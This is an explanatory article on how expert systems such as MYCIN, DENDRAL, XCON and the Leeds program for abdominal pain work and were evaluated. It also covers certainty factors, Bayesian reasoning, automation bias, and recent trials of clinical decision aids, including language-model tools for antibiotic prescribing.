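# Expert systems and formal reasoning aids: when they improve human judgement and when they mislead it

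## What expert systems are and how their help is measured

An expert system is a computer program that uses explicitly recorded expert knowledge to give advice in one field, usually a narrow one such as choosing an antibiotic or working out the structure of an unknown molecule. The user describes a case, the program returns a recommendation or a list of possibilities, and the user decides what to do. Researchers at Stanford University built some of the earliest examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies adopted the technique in the 1980s. Related aids calculate probabilities from records of past cases or check a person's plan against stated constraints. The quality of the answers matters for all of these aids, but less than whether people decide better with the aid than without it and what they do when its advice is wrong.

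In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) say that an expert system should solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily. (MYCIN, their own program, advised doctors on antibiotics.) The last two requirements explain most of the design.

### Rules and the engine that applies them

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules, and the inference engine applies those rules to the case at hand. Because the two are separate, a specialist can correct a rule without anyone rewriting the engine.

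The rules usually take the form "if A and B, then C", and many of them are heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee. Buchanan and Shortliffe give the example of a safe with three dials. Trying every combination will eventually open it, while listening for the tumblers to drop is much faster but sometimes fails. They point out that few medical problems have a practical equivalent of trying every combination, so doctors rely on judgement and experience as well as physiology. A program that advises them has to include some of that judgement.

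Suppose a building surveyor writes down three rules about damp walls:

- Rule 1: If the wall gets wet only after rain, and the wet patch is near the top, then rainwater is coming in from above.
- Rule 2: If rainwater is coming in from above, and the gutter overflows, then the gutter is blocked.
- Rule 3: If the gutter is blocked, then clear it before replastering.

Forward chaining runs from facts to conclusions. A householder enters three observations: the wall gets wet only after rain, the patch is near the top, and the gutter overflows. The first two satisfy Rule 1, so the engine adds "rainwater is coming in from above" to its list of facts. That fact and the overflowing gutter satisfy Rule 2, which concludes that the gutter is blocked. This conclusion satisfies Rule 3, so the program recommends clearing the gutter.

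Backward chaining starts from a hypothesis and works towards the facts it needs. Here the engine starts with "clear the gutter before replastering", which Rule 3 would establish if the gutter were blocked. Rule 2 would establish the blockage if there were an overflow and rainwater from above. To establish the rainwater, Rule 1 requires that the wall gets wet only after rain. No rule can settle that, so the program asks the householder. If the wall also gets wet in dry weather, this line of reasoning fails and the program doesn't need to ask about the gutter.

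Both methods draw the same conclusion from the same facts, but they interact with the user very differently. Forward chaining suits tasks where all the data are available at the start, such as processing a customer's order. Backward chaining, which MYCIN mainly used, suits consultations, where a program could ask far more questions than anyone wants to answer. With either method, the program can print the chain of rules behind its advice, so a sceptical user can find and dispute a rule that seems wrong.

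The surveyor's rules have a gap. If a slipped tile is letting the rain in, and the gutter overflowed only because the storm was exceptionally heavy, all three rules still apply. The program then recommends clearing a gutter that is already clean, and nothing on the screen suggests a mistake. Engineers call this brittleness, which means failing sharply, often without warning, in situations the designers did not foresee.

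### Weighing uncertain evidence

The damp rules treat every step as certain, which real evidence seldom is. MYCIN's designers dealt with this by attaching numerical weights to its rules. Other systems use probability, and for them the basic tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

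Suppose 20 of every 100 houses with damp walls of this kind have a blocked gutter. The gutter overflows in 90% of the houses where it is blocked and in 15% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of an overflow is 90 ÷ 15 = 6. Seeing an overflow therefore multiplies the odds of a blockage by 6, from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. Counting houses gives the same answer, because 18 of the 20 blocked gutters overflow and so do 12 of the other 80, which means 18 of the 30 overflowing gutters are blocked.

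With several findings, one can multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, but only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. A stain on the brickwork under the gutter might also have a ratio of 6 by itself. Multiplying by 6 again would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But earlier overflows probably caused the stain, so multiplying again counts much the same evidence twice, and 90% is too high.

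### From DENDRAL to language models

The approach grew out of DENDRAL, a Stanford project that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started in 1965. Its task was to work out how the atoms in an unknown organic molecule are joined. Lederberg, who was helping to plan experiments for Mars, wanted to identify compounds there that had not been catalogued on Earth. Chemists often identify a molecule's structure with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. DENDRAL could list every arrangement of the atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow. It used specialised chemical knowledge to exclude the implausible ones, then ranked the rest by how well each accounted for the observed fragments.

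Supplying that knowledge was slow. After the chemist Carl Djerassi saw in an early demonstration how little chemistry the program contained, he assigned experts from his laboratory to work with the programmers, one of them almost daily. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) estimate that the encoding took thousands of hours. They credit the project with the first separate knowledge base that people could edit without changing the rest of the code, though they call it debatable whether DENDRAL was the first expert system.

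DENDRAL rivalled non-expert chemists on the classes of compound its knowledge covered, but only a few laboratories used the whole system. Lindsay and colleagues offer several guesses at why, one of which is that it made a real contribution only when it returned somewhere between a dozen and a hundred candidate structures. If it returned just a few, the problem was possibly easy enough for the chemist to have solved unaided, while a thousand candidates left the problem unsolved. The largest problems, where experts most wanted help, were beyond it.

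Commercial interest in expert systems began to grow rapidly around 1982, partly because of the success of XCON, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON checked whether the parts in an order would work together, added missing ones and worked out where each should go in the cabinets. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

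XCON's rules kept changing, however. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside the company, it had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200, and Soloway and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that half of them changed every year, or about sixty a week. New products made old rules obsolete, and because rules use one another's conclusions, changing one can break another. If the surveyor rewords the conclusion of Rule 1, for example, Rule 2 may stop working. The company's engineers needed about a year, and a good deal of help from the university researchers who had built XCON, before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

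Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on a set of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue and found that most had fallen into disuse by 1992, while about a third were thriving. The main reasons for disuse seemed to be that users had not accepted the systems, developers had left, priorities had shifted, or the move from development to maintenance had gone badly, rather than technical or economic failure.

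Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no explicit rule base. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, and the models learn to produce likely continuations. DXplain, by contrast, is a diagnostic expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s and still runs. Its knowledge base holds more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 clinical findings, according to *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025). An editor can look up one of those profiles and correct it, whereas a language model has no such entries and no list of topics that shows where its competence ends. It answers questions on any subject, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

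### The program, the person, and the two together

Researchers can test the program alone, the person alone, or the person with the program. People often quote a result from one of these tests as if it came from another.

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994) tested programs alone. Ten expert clinicians summarised 105 difficult cases from real patients. The investigators entered the data into each program using its developer's vocabulary, then scored the ranked lists of diagnoses it produced. A doctor using such a program on a ward has to decide for herself which findings matter, translate them into the program's terms and judge which diagnosis on the list to believe. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, observed that most studies in the field had emphasised the computer's accuracy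 without having clinicians use it directly.

The separate scores of a doctor and a program don't show how well the doctor will do with the program's help, because that also depends on how often both fail on the same case and how well the doctor chooses between their answers. Suppose the doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the program in 90. If they never fail on the same case, both are right in 70 cases and exactly one is right in the other 30. A doctor who always chose the better answer would then score 100, and one who always chose the worse would score 70, which is less than she scored unaided. If all ten of the program's failures are among the doctor's twenty, her score with the program would be between 80 and 90.

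*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models assess medical scenarios alone with how well people do using them. In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK read scenarios and said what conditions might be involved and what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. When given the full scenarios directly, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. A control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge, did about as well as the people using the models on the course of action and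 significantly better on the conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

The transcripts show two reasons why the models didn't help users more. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full text, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also misread some messages. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Second, users had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. About a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%.

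These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is really ill may describe it differently. But the models alone already named conditions almost perfectly, so more medical knowledge could hardly have closed that gap. A newer model would have to do better in the conversation, by asking about missing symptoms and making the most likely explanation hard to overlook. Tests with simulated users would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues used them in place of the participants, the scores rose and correlated only weakly with the human results.

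A well-known principle in medical informatics, called the fundamental theorem, holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) restates it from a 2009 paper by Charles Friedman. The principle is not a theorem in the mathematical sense, and is more useful as a test for each new aid to pass. The UK trial shows that a capable program can fail to beat the tools people already have. This result does not strictly contradict the principle, since the control group could search the internet.

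### How reliance goes wrong

Much of the research on how people respond to machine advice concerns automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, and some of the best-known experiments took place in simulated cockpits. Four terms describe what a user can get wrong or right:

- A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it, as when a surveyor orders the gutter cleared after looking into it and seeing that it is clean.
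- An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the surveyor overlooks rotten joists that the program never mentioned.
- Under-reliance is ignoring or overriding machine advice that is right.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

An overall score can hide how people use a program's advice. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100. One doctor accepts everything it recommends and scores 90. Another catches all ten of its mistakes but overrules it in ten cases where it was right, so she also scores 90. The first doctor needs a reason to check the program, while the second needs a reason to trust it. To tell them apart, an investigator has to count the good advice each rejected separately from the bad advice each accepted.

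## MYCIN: antibiotic advice at the level of specialists

A doctor treating a severe infection usually has to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism. For the first day or two she has the patient's symptoms and history, some blood results and perhaps a stained sample under the microscope. She picks drugs that work against, or "cover", the most likely organisms and also less likely ones that would be dangerous to leave untreated. Extra drugs cover more organisms, but they cause more side effects and can allow a second infection to develop.

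MYCIN gave advice on choosing antibiotics. Its developers at Stanford started with bacteria in the blood and later added meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN's knowledge base held 200 rules when *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) described it, and almost 500 by 1978.

### One rule in a consultation

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from June 1978 about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. His doctors at Stanford had treated him without MYCIN's help. The laboratory had not yet grown anything from his spinal fluid, and no organisms were visible under the microscope.

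MYCIN worked backwards from the goal of recommending a treatment. For that it needed a list of organisms to cover, and since nobody had seen any, it tried rules that could suggest some from the patient's circumstances. One of them was rule 545, which in plain English comes to this:

> If the patient has meningitis, the infection is bacterial, the stained sample shows no organisms, he has not had neurosurgery, he is more than ten days old, and he caught the infection in hospital, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and two other bacteria.

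The numbers are certainty factors, MYCIN's weights for the strength of evidence.

By question 35, MYCIN had established the first five conditions of rule 545, so it asked about the sixth, whether the man had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program printed the rule, separating the five established conditions from the one it still needed. The user then typed HOW with the number of the condition about bacterial infection, and MYCIN listed seven rules that bore on it and a final evidence strength of 0.98. For the age condition, HOW showed that the user had entered 34 years at question 2.

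MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions just by looking through its record of goals and rules. WHY moved up the chain, from a question to the rule that used the answer, and then to the goal that the rule served. When the program asked whether the patient had serious burns, a first WHY brought up a rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists many drugs. A second WHY brought up the rule for choosing a treatment. HOW moved down the chain, from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

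The user answered yes to question 35, which met the last condition of rule 545. MYCIN multiplies a rule's weight by the certainty of its weakest condition, here the 0.98 for a bacterial infection, so *E. coli* received a certainty of 0.75 × 0.98, or about 0.74. A second rule, based on the man's white blood cell count, raised this to 0.93. After 43 questions, the program recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from his weight. When the user asked for an alternative without ampicillin, the program suggested penicillin and gentamicin.

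For some rules, a doctor could also print the author's reasons and a journal reference. But displaying the rules can't reveal what nobody put into them. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's own book, gives this as an example of brittleness. The team also found that students learned poorly from the rules, because the rules left out most of the underlying medicine that would have made them memorable.

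### What certainty factors mean

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below complete certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference. In the consultation above, the rise from 0.74 to 0.93 implies that the white-cell rule contributed about 0.73, because 0.74 + 0.73 × 0.26 is about 0.93. Evidence against a conclusion has a negative factor and is combined using a slightly different formula. MYCIN generally didn't pursue a condition if its total was 0.2 or less.

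A factor of 0.76 for *E. coli* does not mean that 76 of every 100 such patients have it. The developers had asked specialists how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew the rule's conditions were true. In the original definition, a supporting factor is the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible:

(new probability − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

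Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed how ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can mislead. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first gets a factor of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher.

Adams also showed that the combining formula follows from probability theory, but only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Related findings are therefore counted twice, like the overflowing gutter and the stain beneath it. Even weak evidence adds up quickly: ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to 0.89. According to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them, but redefining them as a rescaled likelihood ratio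 fixes this.

The factors also mixed probability with danger. *Pseudomonas* got extra weight in burned patients because it often kills and most common antibiotics don't work against it. The developers eventually decided that a factor was better understood as a measure of how important it is to act on a conclusion.

MYCIN worked despite all this partly because it needed only a rough list of organisms, since a single drug often covers several of them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the project's book, describes a 1979 experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with coarser factors. When they rounded every factor to 0, a third, two thirds or 1, the list of organisms changed in five cases but the treatment in only one. When they allowed only 0, a half and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. MYCIN's competence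 seems to have come mostly from the medical content of its rules, and much less from the exact numbers.

A program that had to name the single best diagnosis would have had less room for error. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend the belief network as a successor. It represents the links between findings and causes and calculates with ordinary probabilities.

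### The 1979 evaluation

In each of the developers' first two evaluations of MYCIN, specialists approved about 75% of its advice on blood infections, short of the 90% the team had hoped for. But the specialists knew they were assessing a computer, and some had views about whether a computer should be giving such advice at all. *The Problem of Evaluation* points out that nobody knew what score a human expert would have received, either.

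Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by hiding the program's prescriptions among those written by people. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include bacterial meningitis and at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one viral case. The investigators wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on it without changing the program. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They had no time limit and could use any reference books. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

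Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one prescriber was a program. For each case, the judges first wrote down their own choice, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

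| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
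| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so the study is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists, but not that it was better.

The last column is the closest thing in the study to an objective test, because the laboratory eventually identified the organisms. Five of the seven misses came from one case of tuberculous meningitis. However, prescribing more drugs is an easy way to avoid misses. The county hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more selectively and still missed nothing. Its selectivity seems to have lost it some approval.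 In all three cases where its recommendation lacked majority approval from the judges, MYCIN had recommended penicillin alone, and at least half the judges wanted two drugs.

The judges also often disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time, and 53 of the 100 prescriptions were acceptable to between three and five of the eight judges. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, later scored the judges' own choices by their colleagues' verdicts. The judges averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. MYCIN's score of 65% was therefore close to what leading specialists could expect from each other.

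Yu and colleagues considered the small number of cases the study's main limitation. The ten cases were also chosen to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary meningitis patients. No doctor used MYCIN's advice, so the study could not show whether the advice would have improved prescribing, which is a bigger limitation for judging whether expert systems help people.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

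The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. Phoning a specialist was easier than using MYCIN. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 typed answers, and the number rose as the knowledge base grew. Few doctors wanted to type. Some of the information was already on other computers in the same building, but MYCIN had no connection to them, and the team thought the wiring was too expensive for a research program. A doctor who knew the decisive fact could not enter it until the program reached that question.

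The program also needed a computer that most hospitals didn't have, and its knowledge was too narrow to justify buying one. The doctors the team saw every day worked at a teaching hospital and either did not need help with antibiotics or did not want it. The developers seldom met doctors outside universities, who might have needed the help more.

Legal liability is less prominent in the retrospective, which mentions it as a reason doctors need explanations, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why may be negligent. Yu and colleagues had listed legal implications among the questions still to answer, but the retrospective does not give the law as a reason MYCIN was not used on the wards.

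Keeping MYCIN up to date was a more immediate problem. It did well in 1979 partly because it was updated often, sometimes from journal articles too recent to be in any textbook. That work needed doctors and money. The National Institutes of Health paid for the first three years, but after that the team could find funding only for the computer science. By 1977 its medical collaborators were leaving the project.

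The developers later said they had been naive to believe that if they showed a need and built a program that met it, hospitals would adopt it.

### Advice built into the patient's record

In the 1990s Scott Evans and colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City avoided much of the typing by connecting an antibiotic program to the hospital's patient records, laboratory results, X-ray reports, allergy lists and data on which drugs worked against local bacteria. Doctors in the intensive care unit already ordered drugs by computer. The program suggested a drug and a dose adjusted for the patient's kidney and liver function, and the doctor could ignore its advice.

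The team compared the year after the program's introduction with the two years before. Relias Media's *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Anti-Infective*, a summary and commentary on the team's 1998 paper, reports substantially fewer orders for drugs that the patient was allergic to or that did not work against the organism. Excessive doses and side effects also became less common. Mortality was 22% in both periods.

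Doctors overrode the program's recommendations about half the time. When the researchers compared all patients before and after the program was introduced, they found little difference in length of stay or cost. Patients whose doctors followed its advice did have shorter and cheaper stays than the others, but this may be because doctors overrode it mainly for the sickest or most complicated patients, who would have stayed longer anyway.

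We also can't conclude from the override rate alone that doctors relied too little on the program, since they may have been weighing things it left out, as the commentary suggests. When the program clearly helped, it often did so by supplying facts that a busy doctor can overlook, such as an allergy recorded elsewhere in the notes. Better prescribing may not be enough to change mortality in intensive care, where patients face so many other threats to their lives.

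The hospital's later tools had a different user, a specialist team. *Use of computer decision support in an antimicrobial stewardship program (ASP)* (Evans, Olson and colleagues, 2015) describes software that helps this team decide which patients' antibiotics to review first.

### Antibiotic advice today

The strongest recent evidence comes from the four American INSPIRE trials, which tested a much narrower kind of advice than MYCIN's. Extended-spectrum antibiotics work against many bacteria, including some resistant ones, and doctors often prescribe them to patients who don't need them. In the trials, a prompt appeared when a doctor ordered one of these drugs during the first three days of a patient's hospital stay. It estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection and, if the risk was low, recommended a standard antibiotic instead.

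The investigators randomly assigned whole hospitals to either the prompts or routine efforts to improve prescribing, such as educational material and coaching calls. The first two trials, on pneumonia and urinary infections, took place in 59 hospitals. Days of treatment with extended-spectrum drugs fell by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary infections, according to *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (2025), a review of the field. Neither trial found a significant difference in safety or transfers to intensive care.

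Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2025), in *INSPIRE Trial*, then tested the prompts for abdominal infections in 92 hospitals, and Gohil and colleagues ran a parallel trial for skin and soft tissue infections. In 2026 *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* pooled data on the cancer patients from all four trials, whose doctors might be especially reluctant to use a narrower drug. Its abstract reports a 27% fall in extended-spectrum treatment among these patients, again with no observed difference in safety.

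Unlike the MYCIN evaluation, these trials compared doctors who had the advice with doctors who did not. Because they included comparison hospitals, their results are also easier to interpret than the before-and-after figures from LDS. However, the main outcome was how much doctors used the broader drugs, so we can't tell how often doctors who rejected a prompt were right.

Newer tools answer questions in ordinary language. Ask Eolas, a commercial product, searches a hospital's own antibiotic guidelines for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The hospital has to maintain these guidelines anyway, so using them as the knowledge base eases the problem of upkeep. The tool links each answer to its source so that a prescriber can check the answer, much as a MYCIN user could ask WHY.

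*Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool in a simulation with 45 health professionals. Those using Ask Eolas made no prescribing errors, those using an app that presents the guidelines without a language model made six, and those using the guidelines as PDF files made eight. Kelly, in *Zero Prescribing Errors*, a page on the vendor's site, adds that each group had 15 people and that the tool does not use live laboratory results. The result is encouraging for finding and applying a guideline, where the PDF users went wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about real patients. Because the Ask Eolas group made no errors, we also can't estimate from it how often prescribers would act on a wrong answer.

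Tools with this design do give wrong answers. *An antibiotic chatbot*, by Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, describes a similar tool built around the guidelines of Oxford's hospitals, using a fairly small language model that ran on local computers. *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, an EMJ news report on a chatbot of this kind, describes accurate advice in routine cases but also errors that could affect a patient's care. The researchers did not yet consider it safe for routine use. A larger model might make fewer errors, but a prescriber would still need to open the guideline to catch the rest.

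## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain: where the improvement came from

MYCIN's certainty factors were specialists' estimates. In Leeds, a team led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal built a diagnostic program whose numbers came from counting earlier patients. It dealt with acute abdominal pain, meaning undiagnosed pain that had begun within the previous week.

A junior doctor is usually the first to see a patient with acute abdominal pain, and the most urgent question is often whether the patient has appendicitis. If the surgeon waits too long, an inflamed appendix can perforate (burst). But about half the patients in the first Leeds trial had "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no apparent cause, and operating on such patients exposes them to the risks of surgery without benefit. Surgeons call an operation that finds no reason for emergency surgery a negative laparotomy.

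### Counting earlier patients

The doctor examined the patient and filled in a form with the same questions each time. In the early trials, a research assistant typed the answers into the computer. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients, about 600 at first and 6,000 from 13 countries by the 1980s. It then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses, including non-specific pain.

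The table below shows the method with invented numbers and only three diagnoses. Guarding is a tensing of the abdominal muscles when the doctor presses on them.

| Diagnosis | Earlier patients, out of 100 | Share with pain in the lower right | Share with guarding | Expected number with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 50 | 30% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Appendicitis | 30 | 80% | 70% | 16.8 |
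| Gallbladder inflammation | 20 | 5% | 50% | 0.5 |

Suppose a new patient has both findings. Among the 50 earlier patients with non-specific pain, about 50 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3 would have had both. The same calculation gives 16.8 for appendicitis and 0.5 for gallbladder inflammation, for a total of 20.3. Appendicitis accounts for 16.8 of the 20.3, so the program calculates its probability as 83%. Non-specific pain is second at 15%.

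Multiplying the shares treats the findings as independent, which seems to do little harm to accuracy in diagnosing abdominal pain. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* (Todd and Stamper, 1994) compared several methods on 1,270 cases of suspected gynaecological origin and found that allowing for links between findings did not significantly improve accuracy.

The quality of the counts mattered more. In a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman recalls that the team tried replacing the counts with doctors' own estimates of the same frequencies, which would have saved collecting records, but the program became significantly less accurate. The team also checked whether doctors meant the same thing by each item on the form, then dropped the items that doctors interpreted very differently and defined the others precisely.

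### From 304 patients to eight hospitals

The first trial ran for most of 1971 at the General Infirmary in Leeds and covered 304 patients. The team gave the program the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each patient. They did not show its answers to the surgeons. The program's top diagnosis was right in 279 cases (91.8%), and the most senior clinician to see the patient was right in 242 (79.6%). That clinician often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs were clearer. The surgeons wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had non-specific pain, and the program did so in six.

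The 1972 report of this trial made the program famous, but it compared the program alone with the surgeons alone. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 on the longer trial, which closed in August 1972. The program was right in 91.5% of 552 cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%. The trial also gave the first hint of a change in the surgeons themselves, who improved markedly as it went on. The proportion of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and negative laparotomies fell sharply too. After the trial closed, both figures moved back towards their earlier levels.

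The perforation figures come from few patients. If appendicitis was as common as in the first trial, only about 150 of the 552 patients had it. The reversal is still informative, because a lasting change at the hospital, such as the arrival of a better surgeon, would not have ended with the trial. It also differs from skill loss, since the surgeons fell back towards their old standard and not below it. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that clinicians had benefited from constant feedback on their diagnoses and from the discipline of preparing information for a computer.

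A study in the same hospital's emergency department supports that explanation. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, followed 1,196 patients. The doctors filled in a structured sheet and made their diagnosis before the computer made its own, so they did not have the program's opinion when they diagnosed each patient. They received both sets of results at regular intervals. Their accuracy for surgical disorders rose from 40% before the study to 61%, and the share of patients they sent home without ill effects rose from 20% to 39%.

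The largest British trial tested whether ordinary hospitals could get similar benefits. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, collected data on 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight centres. They compared a baseline period with a period in which doctors had the forms and, in most cases, a small desktop computer. The first doctor's diagnosis matched the final one in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% afterwards. Part of the rise came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of cases without one fell from 14% to 2%. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

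Patients seemed to benefit. The perforation rate in appendicitis fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and negative laparotomies fell from 313 a year to 174. In three emergency departments, doctors admitted 26.3% of patients with non-specific pain, down from 40.9%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

One district hospital kept its gains for twelve years, so the novelty of a trial can't easily explain all of them. But other changes in surgery over that period could also have contributed.

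### The form, the feedback and the computer

Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, reviewed this work and found poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. Sutton accepted that patients had done better after hospitals introduced the system, but attributed much of the effect to the structured forms and some to the feedback. On this view, researchers should concentrate on the forms and feedback and leave the computer out.

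A before-and-after comparison can't show what improved the doctors' diagnoses, because the hospitals changed several things at once. Doctors began using a form with agreed definitions, and many got a computer's opinion and reports on their own accuracy. In some hospitals an assistant followed up each case. The doctors also knew that researchers were watching, which can itself improve people's work (the Hawthorne effect). Any one of these changes could have produced most of the rise in accuracy from 46% to 65%.

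Adams and colleagues tried to separate the main ingredients in four of their eight centres. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, all of which used the form. One group had only the form, a second also had the computer, a third had feedback instead of the computer, and a fourth had everything. They give these averages for initial diagnosis:

| Support | Correct initial diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.7% |
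| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The form raised accuracy by 11 percentage points and the computer by another 8. A statistical analysis found that both contributions were significant and about equal in size. This is the best evidence in the study that the computer did something the form could not. But Adams and colleagues do not report assigning the doctors at random, and each group had only about 28 of the 112 doctors, so a few unusually good ones could have noticeably raised a group's average.

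In a much smaller study, *Acute abdominal pain* (1987), the gain among doctors came entirely from the form. Junior doctors who used structured history sheets were right in 69% of 65 cases, while others without the sheets were right in 51% of 70 cases. Medical students with no surgical training who used the computer were right in 69.5% of 46 cases. The computer apparently brought novices up to the level of junior doctors with a form, which might matter on a ship or in a remote clinic with no doctor. This result is weaker evidence about what the computer would add for doctors.

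Hasman suggests that the form helped so much because doctors using it collected more of the relevant information. For example, a blank space on the page can remind a tired junior doctor who has already decided on appendicitis to ask about earlier attacks. The form therefore improves the evidence before any program analyses it. It also gives other members of the surgical team a fuller record to check, and in the eight-centre study they corrected 37% of wrong initial diagnoses, up from 27% at baseline.

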